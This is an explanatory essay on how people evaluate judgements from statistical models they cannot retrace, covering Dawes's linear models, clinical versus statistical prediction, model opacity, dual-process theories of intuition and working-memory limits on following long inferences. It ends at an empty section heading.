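# How people evaluate and check judgements from statistical models they cannot inspect step by step

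## What a statistical judgement is and why its steps cannot be retraced

A statistical model is a rule, set using past cases, that turns several measurements of a case into one judgement about it. The judgement may be a probability (that a borrower will repay), a ranking (of applicants for a course) or a category (which of two illnesses a patient has). Some models are simple enough to work out with pencil and paper. A neural network, the kind of model behind present-day chatbots, may have billions of adjustable numbers. Banks, hospitals and admissions offices use models of many sizes, and often a person still has to decide whether to accept the result.

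That person can check the judgement by following an argument for it, comparing it with intuition (a judgement that comes to mind without stated steps, often from patterns learned by experience), auditing the evidence, correcting the result from knowledge of the case, reading an explanation, or looking up how often the model has been right. People have long disagreed about whether someone needs reasons they can follow before acting on a judgement, or whether a tested record is enough.

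### An argument and a score

Suppose a graduate programme in psychology is considering an applicant, and a member of the admissions committee argues against her:

1. Students who arrive without any statistics fail the first-year methods course.
2. This applicant has no statistics.
3. So she will fail the methods course.
4. Students who fail the methods course leave the programme.
5. So she will leave the programme.

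This is explicit reasoning because it reaches a conclusion through stated steps that a person can examine separately. It is also an inference chain because the conclusion in line 3 serves as a premise for line 5. A colleague who disagrees can point to the line she thinks is wrong. If she remembers students who learned statistics over the summer and passed, line 1 is false as stated, and the argument no longer supports line 5.

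*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, describes a model for graduate admissions that uses three cues, the pieces of evidence on which a person or model bases a judgement. The cues are the applicant's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, a standard admissions test), her undergraduate grade point average (GPA), and the selectivity of her college on a scale from 1 to 6. Dawes asked how a judge should compare an applicant who has a GRE score of 750 and a GPA of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Because the cues are on different scales, the usual first step is to subtract the cue's average from each value and divide by the cue's standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. For illustration, suppose the averages for GRE, GPA and selectivity are 650, 3.5 and 3, the standard deviations are 100, 0.2 and 1, and the two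 applicants' colleges are rated 4 and 3.

| | GRE | GPA | College | Score, equal weights (⅓ each) | Score, weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 750 → +1.0 | 3.3 → −1.0 | 4 → +1.0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Applicant B | 680 → +0.3 | 3.7 → +1.0 | 3 → 0 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

B scores higher with equal weights, and A scores higher with the other weights. Neither calculation contains anything like line 1 of the argument. A's poor grades lowered her total and her other cues raised it, so her grades alone did not decide the result. A critic may feel that 0.2 is too little weight for grades, but 0.2 is not a statement about A that could be false. The only way to settle the disagreement is to check which weights have predicted better over many past students. Statistical combination means turning many cues into one judgement by a rule fitted to past cases, as here.

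The standard measure of a single cue's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If 40 percent of the students who did well had a GRE score as high as A's, against 20 percent of those who did badly, the ratio is 2. If her grades have a ratio of 0.5 and her college 1.5, then even odds that she will do well become 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5, or three to two, which is a probability of 60 percent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a weighted sum can give the same result. The multiplication is only valid if the cues are independent among students who do well and also among those who do badly. If selective colleges chose their students partly by test scores, multiplying the ratios for GRE and college counts some of the same evidence twice, and 60 percent is too high.

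One applicant's outcome can't show whether a 60 percent chance of success was the right prediction. The figure makes sense as a claim about a group, that about 60 in 100 of the applicants who receive it should do well. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for choosing among applicants, as it is when it gives every applicant the overall success rate.

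### Where the weights come from

With three cues the model is an equation:

predicted outcome = a + w₁ × GRE + w₂ × GPA + w₃ × college

The analyst knows each past student's cues and outcome, and the error is the difference between the outcome and the prediction. Regression, the most common fitting method, chooses the constant a and the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. With few cases, the weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Analysts guard against this with cross-validation, fitting the weights on some cases and testing them on others. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights.

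The fitted weight on a cue therefore depends on every student in the sample and on which other cues are in the equation. If the analyst drops the college rating, the weight on grades will usually change.

Training a neural network extends the same idea. A program runs a past case through the network, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very large number of cases. The network consists of layers of weighted sums, and each layer's results pass through a simple curved or bent function before they enter the next, so the effect of one weight on the answer depends on a great many others. No one wrote the weights, and in general no single weight corresponds to a sentence such as "students without statistics fail the methods course", so someone who looks up a weight and finds that it is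 0.013 has no grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

### Opaque models

A model is opaque if a person cannot, in practice, follow how it gets from evidence to judgement. Philosophers mostly start from the definition for scientific computations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. Humphreys argues that the computations in simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice, and the same is true of models fitted to data.

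His definition is relative to a person, and what counts as a relevant element can vary too. One mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to state. Humphreys also rejects the reply that someone could in principle do all the arithmetic by hand, since scientists have to work with what people can do in practice. A full printout would not help much either. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. A complete list of a network's weights would be similarly unhelpful.

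By contrast, the three-cue formula is not opaque in Humphreys's sense to anyone who has the data and some training, but it still contains no premise that a reader could remove. The absence of premises and the size of the computation are separate obstacles to retracing a judgement, and people who complain about "black boxes" often mean both.

Models can also be opaque for reasons that have nothing to do with size, and the remedies differ:

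- **The model is secret.** A company may refuse to publish its scoring formula, which could be as short as the one above. Disclosure cures this.
- **The reader lacks training.** The formula is public, but the person who has to act on it cannot read it. Teaching helps, and so does hiring an expert.
- **The computation is too large for anyone.** Neither disclosure nor training cures this, so a court that orders a company to hand over its network's weights has dealt with the secrecy and nothing else.

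In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) notes that most accounts attribute opacity to people's limitations, whether a lack of skill (Burrell, whom he cites) or human nature (Humphreys). He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from these limitations. Beisbart (2021) treats opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems more useful for someone who wants to check a judgement. A partial explanation might well make an outcome easier to understand, but it could never meet Humphreys's definition, which requires knowledge of every relevant element.

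Human judgement is not transparent either. A post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that opacity in Humphreys's sense also applies to self-knowledge, since people cannot access many of their own brain processes, even when the inputs and outputs are plain. An experienced clinician who looks at a file and concludes "psychotic" may be no better able to retrace the steps than an engineer trying to retrace those of a neural network. Psychologists had been asking whether human or statistical judgements are more often right for decades before neural networks were in common use.

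### Clinical against statistical prediction

The question arose in practical work where people must predict behaviour from a file of mixed evidence. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole in Pennsylvania, where a state board considers offenders with maximum sentences of two years or more once they have served half. Board members could enter the evidence into a formula, or they could weigh it in their heads, which psychologists call clinical prediction even outside a clinic.

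Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, compared the two methods in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. According to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), he reviewed 20 studies on subjects including academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas outperformed the people. An assessment of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), credits him with making the question central to applied psychology and with showing, against many objections, that it was a real one.

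Dawes found that the weights hardly needed fitting. His own data came from 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty had rated from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). He measured the accuracy of predictions by their correlation with these ratings, which is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. The three cues correlated .48 with the ratings when weighted equally and .38 with fitted, cross-validated weights. The admissions committee's scores correlated .19, although this figure comes from only 23 of the students, because the committee's scale had changed from year to year.

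Dawes reported this result alongside four others. In each task, he and his colleague Corrigan also tried a "model of the judge", whose weights were chosen to imitate a human judge's past decisions, and 10,000 models with random weights. In the random models, they fixed only whether each cue counted for or against.

| Task | Human judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, cross-validated |
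|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois students judging | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon students judging | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

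Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnoses, which had 861 patients for 11 cues. The two grade studies had 90 students for 10 cues, well below the 15 or 20 cases per cue that Dawes recommended.

Crude weights do well because weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank people similarly even when the weights differ. If X and Y are unrelated standardised cues, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80 (their covariance is 4 and each has a variance of 5), although each score gives double weight to a different cue. The correlation is higher still when the cues correlate positively, as test scores and grades often do. So the choice of weights matters little over a whole pool of applicants, provided that every weight has the right sign, but it can still decide who gets in when two applicants are as close as A and B. A good record over the pool is therefore compatible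 with a nearly arbitrary choice between two people, which makes it hard to defend one decision by citing the record.

According to Dawes, people are good at knowing which cues to look for but bad at combining them. His best evidence is a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

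Critics said that the studies had used the wrong judges. Dawes replied that nobody had produced better ones, and that in the psychiatric study only 5 of 29 clinicians did better than a model with equal weights and none did better than one with fitted weights. He knew of one published exception, and it was to the narrower claim that a model of a judge beats the judge. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, compared with 72 percent for models of the officers. A reanalysis with rescaled data reversed that result. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave 80 percent accuracy.

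By 2000 there were enough studies to pool statistically in a meta-analysis. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour, 136 of them by Dietvorst and colleagues' count. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface in which Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. These figures suggest that many of the studies, perhaps half, came out close to a tie. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental-health practitioners found a similar advantage for formulas, 13 percent in its strictest sample. The size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction and the amount of information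 available.

The direction of these results looks secure, but their scope is narrower than people sometimes assume. Dawes claimed only that no study had shown clinical judgement to be superior when the person and the formula used the same codable inputs. His claim doesn't cover cases where the person also uses knowledge that no one has coded. The outcomes were mostly near-term and easy to score, such as grades and diagnoses. Admissions studies could follow only the students who got in. Because the committee had selected those students using its own ratings, this probably lowers the correlation of its ratings with outcomes more than it lowers the formula's.

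Correlation is also a limited measure. Dawes defended it for choosing the best few from a pool, where only the order matters, but a score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. More accurate predictions may also do little to improve the final decision. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 13,000 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Adding GRE scores to GPA substantially improved predictions of first-year grades, but using those better predictions to choose students only modestly improved the expected academic results of the students chosen.

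The formulas that Dawes tested were short, which matters most for the problem of opacity. A sceptical clinician could have read the whole three-cue model and objected to a cue. The model's success is good evidence that combining cues statistically can beat expert judgement, but much weaker evidence that people lose nothing when they cannot read the model at all.

The comparisons also tested a person working alone against a formula working alone. They did not measure reliance, which is how far a person's final decision follows the model when they can see its output. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A formula that is 10 percent more accurate does not help an office that ignores it, and many offices ignored such formulas. Dietvorst and colleagues called the tendency to prefer a human forecaster over a better statistical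 one "algorithm aversion". Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that tried the formula for telling neurosis from psychosis and dropped it because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no one who had found a clinician who did better.

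## Reasoning, intuition and learned pattern recognition

The Ann Arbor hospital staff who dropped the formula for telling neurosis from psychosis were comparing its output with their own judgement. The value of that comparison depends on how they had reached their judgement and whether the reasons they could give for it had influenced it, and psychologists disagree about both.

### Fast and slow thinking

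In a well-known puzzle, someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, the bat is $1 dearer than the ball, and people have to work out the ball's price. It is 5 cents, but nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. When the psychologist Shane Frederick studied how students answer this puzzle, about half got it wrong at universities such as MIT and Harvard, and about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones, according to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Many intelligent people don't check their answer, even though it takes only a few seconds.

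The usual explanation is dual-process theory, which Güss and Powell (2026) still count among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define its two types of thinking narrowly. Type 2 thinking requires working memory, the small store in which people hold and relate items while thinking, and lets them reason about an imagined situation while keeping it separate from their beliefs about the real one. Type 1 thinking doesn't need working memory and runs automatically when triggered. Other familiar contrasts, such as fast against slow or unconscious against conscious, often accompany this distinction but don't define it. Evans and Stanovich also reject the popular belief that errors always come from Type 1 thinking and right answers always come from Type 2.

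Evans and Stanovich think that Type 1 thinking supplies a default answer, which the person may or may not then examine with Type 2 thinking. Daniel Kahneman, who made the names "System 1" and "System 2" famous, has a theory with the same structure. Evans and Stanovich have given up those names because the names suggest exactly two systems in the brain. A clinician's instant "psychotic" would be a default answer, and the five-line argument against the applicant would be Type 2 thinking. If this is right, a stated reason is better evidence than a hunch when the person has used it to test the hunch, but answers to the bat-and-ball problem suggest that people often skip this test.

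Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, object that nobody has shown that mental processes fall into two types. They discuss four features that psychologists commonly group together: whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes their discussion of the bat-and-ball puzzle. They call the answer "10 cents" uncontrollable, because no experimenter has found a way to make people think of 8 or 13 cents first, but also intentional, because it only occurs to someone who is trying to solve the puzzle. The usual grouping assigns those two features to different types of process.

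Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues, including Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, replied that the theory needs only one dividing feature and that current theorists had already abandoned the bundles. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) quoted passages in which the same people still described Type 1 thinking as fast, effortless and unconscious all at once. They added that a theory whose one defining feature correlates with nothing else cannot predict anything. The quotations are awkward for the theorists, but the point about prediction seems too strong. If Type 2 thinking needs working memory, people whose working memory is busy with another task should fail to reach the answers that depend on Type 2 thinking, and experimenters can test that.

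*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments whose results are a problem for the theory of fast and slow thinking. In some, people had to answer under time pressure or while memorising something else. In one of the largest, which used many of the classic reasoning problems, these constraints lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent. In other experiments, participants answered each problem twice, first as fast as they could, usually while memorising something, and then with as much time as they liked. Those who were right the second time had usually been right the first time. Some corrected a wrong first answer by thinking about it, but this was uncommon.

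De Neys concedes that nobody can prove that a participant did no deliberate thinking in those first few seconds, but shorter deadlines and heavier memory loads have not changed the pattern. He attributes it to people learning some rules so well that they no longer have to work through them. For example, a person might be offered a prize for drawing a red marble from either a small tray with 1 red marble in 10 or a big tray with 9 in 100. The larger number of red marbles makes the big tray intuitively appealing, but after years of fractions at school, the person also has an intuition to choose the small tray because its proportion of red marbles is higher.

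He suggests that people start to deliberate when two intuitions are about equally strong. If I₁ and I₂ are their strengths on a scale from 0 to 1, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation begins when U passes some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the pull of the big tray is 0.8. Someone whose intuition about ratios has a strength of 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.5, so she chooses the big tray without further thought. If the strength were 0.7, her uncertainty would be 0.9 and she would stop to think. Deliberation then changes the strengths and ends when U falls below the threshold again. One thing people do while deliberating is look for an argument in favour of an answer they already have. On this model, a person who finds a plausible argument for the big tray will feel less uncertain and stop thinking, although she is still wrong.

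If De Neys is right, a person's hunch and stated reason are often not independent evidence. Someone who gives a correct argument may already have had the correct answer, and the same goes for incorrect arguments and wrong answers. The argument is still useful to other people, who can check its steps regardless of how its author produced it.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, thought that intuition was nothing more than recognition. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. Kahneman and Klein accept this definition. Simon and his colleague William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which is why a good move can come to mind without the master calculating the alternatives.

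Gary Klein found something similar among the commanders of fire crews. They usually thought of only one course of action, which they arrived at by recognition, although he had expected them to compare two. They then reasoned about that plan by imagining carrying it out. They adjusted it if they saw a problem, and turned to another only if they could not fix it.

The judgements of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit are a closer parallel to those of opaque models. The nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking them in detail about particular incidents. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another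 hospital and wrote a training programme. A doctor who ignored the nurses until they could give reasons would have lost time that the infants needed. Kahneman and Klein don't say how often the nurses raised false alarms, which a doctor would also want to know.

On the recognition view, a trained hunch can be better evidence than a stated reason, because an expert can recognise more than she can put into words. People can also sometimes check a judgement that they could never have made themselves. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw chess patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, but those grandmasters could see that the ideas were sound once someone led them through the moves. This kind of check requires a series of steps to follow, which a weighted sum does not provide.

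### Reasons for other people

In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) propose that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. They doubt that it exists to correct intuition. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, so they benefit from being persuasive and hard to fool. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, adds that reasoning is itself largely unconscious and effortless, a kind of intuition about whether one thing is a good reason for another.

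This would explain why people who reason alone tend to collect arguments for what they already believe and why, when they have no firm belief, they tend to choose the option that is easiest to defend, even if it isn't the best. An admissions officer who expects to justify each decision to a dean might therefore give extra weight to test scores because they are easy to cite.

The theory's supporters point to how much better people reason in groups. In the best-known version of a task by Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. *Reasoning as a social competence* reports that about 10 percent of people solve the standard version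 alone, and describes the improvement in groups as striking. Mercier does not claim that discussion always helps, and early studies of groups often found lost motivation or more extreme opinions. Discussion seems to work when members want the same outcome but disagree about how to get it.

The group results are good evidence that people judge other people's arguments better than their own, but weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved. Someone could accept Mercier and Sperber's account of its origin and still think that people now also use reasoning to plan and to think through possibilities. For someone checking a model, the practical implication is that a reason one person has produced alone mainly shows what she can defend, and it becomes better evidence when someone who disagrees has tried and failed to find fault with it.

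### When to trust a hunch

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitions go wrong, while much of Klein's work showed the opposite, but when they set out to map their disagreement they found that they mostly agreed. Confidence is no guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a mistaken one feels the same. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was sure that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he went on feeling just as sure. People tend to be confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and redundant.

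Kahneman and Klein therefore look at how the person could have learned. They trust an intuition under two conditions:

- **The environment is regular.** There are cues that stand in a stable relation to what happens next, whether or not the expert can name them. A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses. Public information about a share gives almost no sign of its future price, because the price would already reflect it.
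- **The person has had a chance to learn the cues.** This takes long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Regularity does not require certainty. Poker players can't know which card comes next, but good players reliably make better bets.

An earlier review by James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether experienced people showed real expertise. He found it in test pilots, accountants and livestock judges, but not in stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists or college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because skill at one part of a job does not extend to the rest. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, the decision researchers Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be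 specified.

The conditions help explain why clinicians did badly when Meehl and later researchers compared them with formulas. Kahneman and Klein point out that those studies mostly concerned noisy or very complex situations, and that none showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. Clinicians missed weak cues and used cues inconsistently. Their poor results seem to reflect how poorly people are suited to this kind of task more than any general incompetence.

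### The same conditions for a trained model

Neural networks and human intuition both reach judgements from patterns without stated steps, but this does not show that they work in the same way. In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) built a tiny network with one pathway labelled "intuition" and another labelled "deliberation", and trained both to predict how people answer 64 logic problems. The deliberation pathway's predictions correlated .82 with people's answers, compared with .73 for the intuition pathway, but the deliberation pathway also had nearly three times as many adjustable numbers. Anthony warns that the result does not show that the network is an instance of dual-process theory. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are more useful here because they concern the relation between a judge and its environment, and can be applied without assuming anything about how the judge works inside.

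Like human intuition, a statistical model needs some regularity to learn from, however much data it has. But it can use weaker regularities than a person can, because a fitting program can detect cues too weak for a person to notice, and the resulting formula applies them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do clearly better than people in environments with only weak regularities, and also in highly predictable ones, where people err mainly through occasional lapses of attention.

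A model needs feedback too, but it does not need it quickly, since its training data can include outcomes that took ten years to arrive. It does need many similar cases with correctly recorded outcomes. Misleading feedback is as dangerous for a model as for a person. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He was infecting them by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients. A model fitted to the ward's records would learn to use his suspicion as a strong predictor of typhoid. It would also pass a test on new patients from the same ward, as long as he kept examining them.

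For algorithms specifically, Kahneman and Klein also require an adequate list of variables and conditions that are unlikely to change in a way that makes the formula obsolete. Human experts have some protection against change, because part of real expertise is noticing that a case is strange. Some physicians, for example, realise that a patient fits no familiar category and deliberately search for the diagnosis. The three-cue admissions formula would score an applicant from a country with a different grading scale in the same way as any other applicant, unless someone had added a check.

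A model's confidence is easier to check than an expert's if the model states probabilities. An analyst can compare thousands of these with what happened to see whether they are calibrated, while few experts have written down enough predictions for such a comparison. People can also ask whether the model's training data meets the conditions for trusting intuition, and a test on new cases can answer some of these questions directly.

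### What people know about their own judgements

The reason a person gives for rejecting a model's judgement may not be what caused her to reject it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. About 40 percent chose the pair at the far right and 12 percent the pair at the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

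Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by drawing on general ideas about what would be a plausible cause. When those ideas happen to be correct, so is the explanation. The stockings are an extreme case, because there was no good reason for the choice. But the same thing happens with questions that do have sensible answers. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 then give much higher estimates of the average than people who are first asked about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein put the expected gap between the estimates at $35,000, half the difference between the two figures. The higher figure brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind, and people influenced in this way confidently deny it.

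Other researchers have measured self-knowledge by asking a judge to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each one matters to her. They then compare her points with the weights in a regression fitted to her actual judgements, like Dawes's models of the judge. She might, for example, give four cues 30, 30, 20 and 20 points when the fitted weights are 60, 25, 10 and 5. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found that judges usually relied on a few cues more than they thought and overstated the importance of minor ones.

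Part of this mismatch may come from the regression rather than from a lack of insight, because fitted weights are unstable when cues correlate with each other. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later found that many people could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's, which suggests that they knew more about their judgements than they could express as numbers. Still, looking at an admissions officer's past decisions is a better way to find out whether she gives grades the weight she claims than asking her.

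### Choosing between reason and intuition

Yoel Inbar, Jeremy Cone and Thomas Gilovich found in *People's Intuitions About Intuitive Insight and Intuitive Choice* (2010) that people decide whether to reason or use intuition based on how the task appears. People think they should reason about a choice if it seems precise, open to objective evaluation, or easy to divide into steps, but they prefer to use intuition if it seems a matter of taste or overall impression. When the researchers changed these features of a task, they changed which approach people favoured.

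This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it has little to do with Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Recognising a sick infant and judging an applicant's character from an interview both feel like matters of overall impression, yet the nurses' intuition was good and Kahneman's intuition about officer candidates was poor. People can't tell from how a task looks whether they have ever received useful feedback on it. How a task looks may also affect what they expect from a model. Someone who thinks a decision calls for reasons may want reasons from an algorithm too, even where experts make that decision by recognition.

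### The charge of a double standard

It may be unfair to demand that algorithms be transparent if human judges cannot retrace their own judgements either. People may make this demand because they overestimate how well they understand each other. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people also overrate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated their understanding of a device, wrote a full explanation of how it worked, and then gave themselves a lower rating.

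Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner applied the method to decisions in *The Human Black-Box* (2022). People rated how well they understood how a decision-maker reached a judgement, tried to explain it, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell further when the decision-maker was a human than when it was an algorithm. Bonezzi and his colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does it the same way, but are less inclined to assume this about an algorithm. The study shows that the sense of understanding is partly an illusion, though people can often predict what a colleague will do by imagining themselves in her place.

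In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues conclude that many demands on algorithms are unrealistically high. A judge explains a sentence by saying what she believed and what she was trying to achieve. The law accepts these reasons, and nobody asks what happened in her brain. Zerilli and his colleagues think algorithms should offer the same practical kind of explanation, and that people should not insist on an account of internal workings that no human could match.

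Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people, and apply their argument to automated transport. A driver who swerves has a fraction of a second to react and could not have prepared an account of what she would do. The engineers of an automated car have years to test how it responds, so it seems fair to ask more of them.

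Much of this dispute depends on why someone wants transparency. The evidence on self-knowledge defeats the argument that algorithms should reveal their steps because human judges do, but other arguments remain. A lender may use one formula to decide a million applications, so any mistake in it is repeated, whereas the mistakes of a thousand loan officers partly cancel out. People also have much more experience of how other people go wrong than of how models do.

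The stricter demand can also be easier for an algorithm to meet than for a person. If the rejected applicant asks whether a GPA of 3.7 would have changed the decision, anyone with access to the formula can enter the new figure and find out. The committee member can only say what she thinks she would have done, and the studies of stated and fitted weights give the applicant some reason to doubt her answer.

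## How far people can follow a long chain of inference

The committee member's argument against the applicant has only five lines, so a colleague can easily check each one. But a mathematical proof or a criminal case can run to hundreds of steps, and someone who checks every one may have forgotten the first by the time she reaches the last.

The philosopher René Descartes described this difficulty in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* (c. 1628; trans. Anscombe and Geach, 1954). He recognised only two sure routes to knowledge, intuition and deduction. Intuition, in his sense, means grasping a simple truth so clearly that no doubt remains, such as that a triangle has three sides. Deduction connects such truths in a series. He argued that nobody can see a long series at a glance, so the certainty of its conclusion depends on remembering that each link was sound.

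Suppose someone has worked out how a quantity A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, but does not yet see how A relates to E. Descartes advised running through the relations repeatedly, until she can move from first to last so quickly that she leaves hardly anything to memory. He warned against haste, because missing a single link makes the conclusion uncertain.

Rehearsing a chain of inference helps people remember its steps, and may reveal a gap they missed the first time. It is less useful for finding a wrong step, because repetition can make a mistake feel familiar, as can happen when people proofread their own writing. Descartes had little reason to worry about this because he thought that people skip steps but never make a mistake in deduction itself.

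### How much a person can hold at once

Three centuries later, psychologists began to measure the memory that Descartes was trying to help. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller noted that people can repeat back about seven unrelated items, such as digits, and can sort stimuli into about seven categories along a single dimension, such as the pitch of a tone. Miller suspected that the match was a coincidence. He thought it more important that people can remember more by grouping items into chunks, each of which counts as one item. The twelve digits 911 007 101 123 are only four chunks to someone who recognises each group of three, such as 911 as an emergency number.

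That example comes from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, which also describes psychologist Nelson Cowan's lower estimate of about four chunks. Even that may be too high. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently repeating the words they had to remember, they recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was one word or a well-learned pair. Capacity also varies with the material. People can recall about eight digits but only about six concrete words, and four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes. These figures therefore can't be converted into a maximum number of steps for an argument.

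People can also remember items but lose track of which belongs where. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (2019), Klaus Oberauer asked participants to remember word lists of different lengths, then tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly confused the word with another from the same list and very rarely chose one that had not been there. Someone following a long argument might similarly remember all the premises but forget which of them supports which conclusion, although Oberauer did not test arguments.

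To follow an argument, people must relate items as well as remember them. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and three colleagues used graphs of statistical interactions to test how many variables people can relate at once. An interaction occurs when the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, if people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake, there is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If the difference in that preference between chocolate and carrot is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way.

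*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) describes an experiment in which 30 academics had to complete descriptions of interactions between variables to match sets of bar graphs. Halford chose interactions because a person can't solve them by considering two variables at a time. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. Some participants said that everything fell apart during the four-way problems and they had to go back. With five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

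The experiment tested 30 people with one kind of graph, which is weak evidence for a universal limit, and long practice with a particular subject might raise the limit. But the participants were academics working on problems that contained all the information they needed, and most people who have to check a model's judgement are in a worse position. Halford was concerned that overloaded workers may switch to a simplified version of the task and decide wrongly. A person checking a model could likewise check a simpler judgement than the one it made, and honestly believe she had checked the original.

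The length of a chain mostly burdens a reader's memory, because she can take it one link at a time. Interacting cues cause a different problem, because she has to consider them together. The admissions formula is easy in both respects. An extra tenth of a grade point adds the same amount to every applicant's score, so she can consider each cue separately. In a neural network, she might have to consider dozens of interacting cues at once.

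### What chunks and notes relieve

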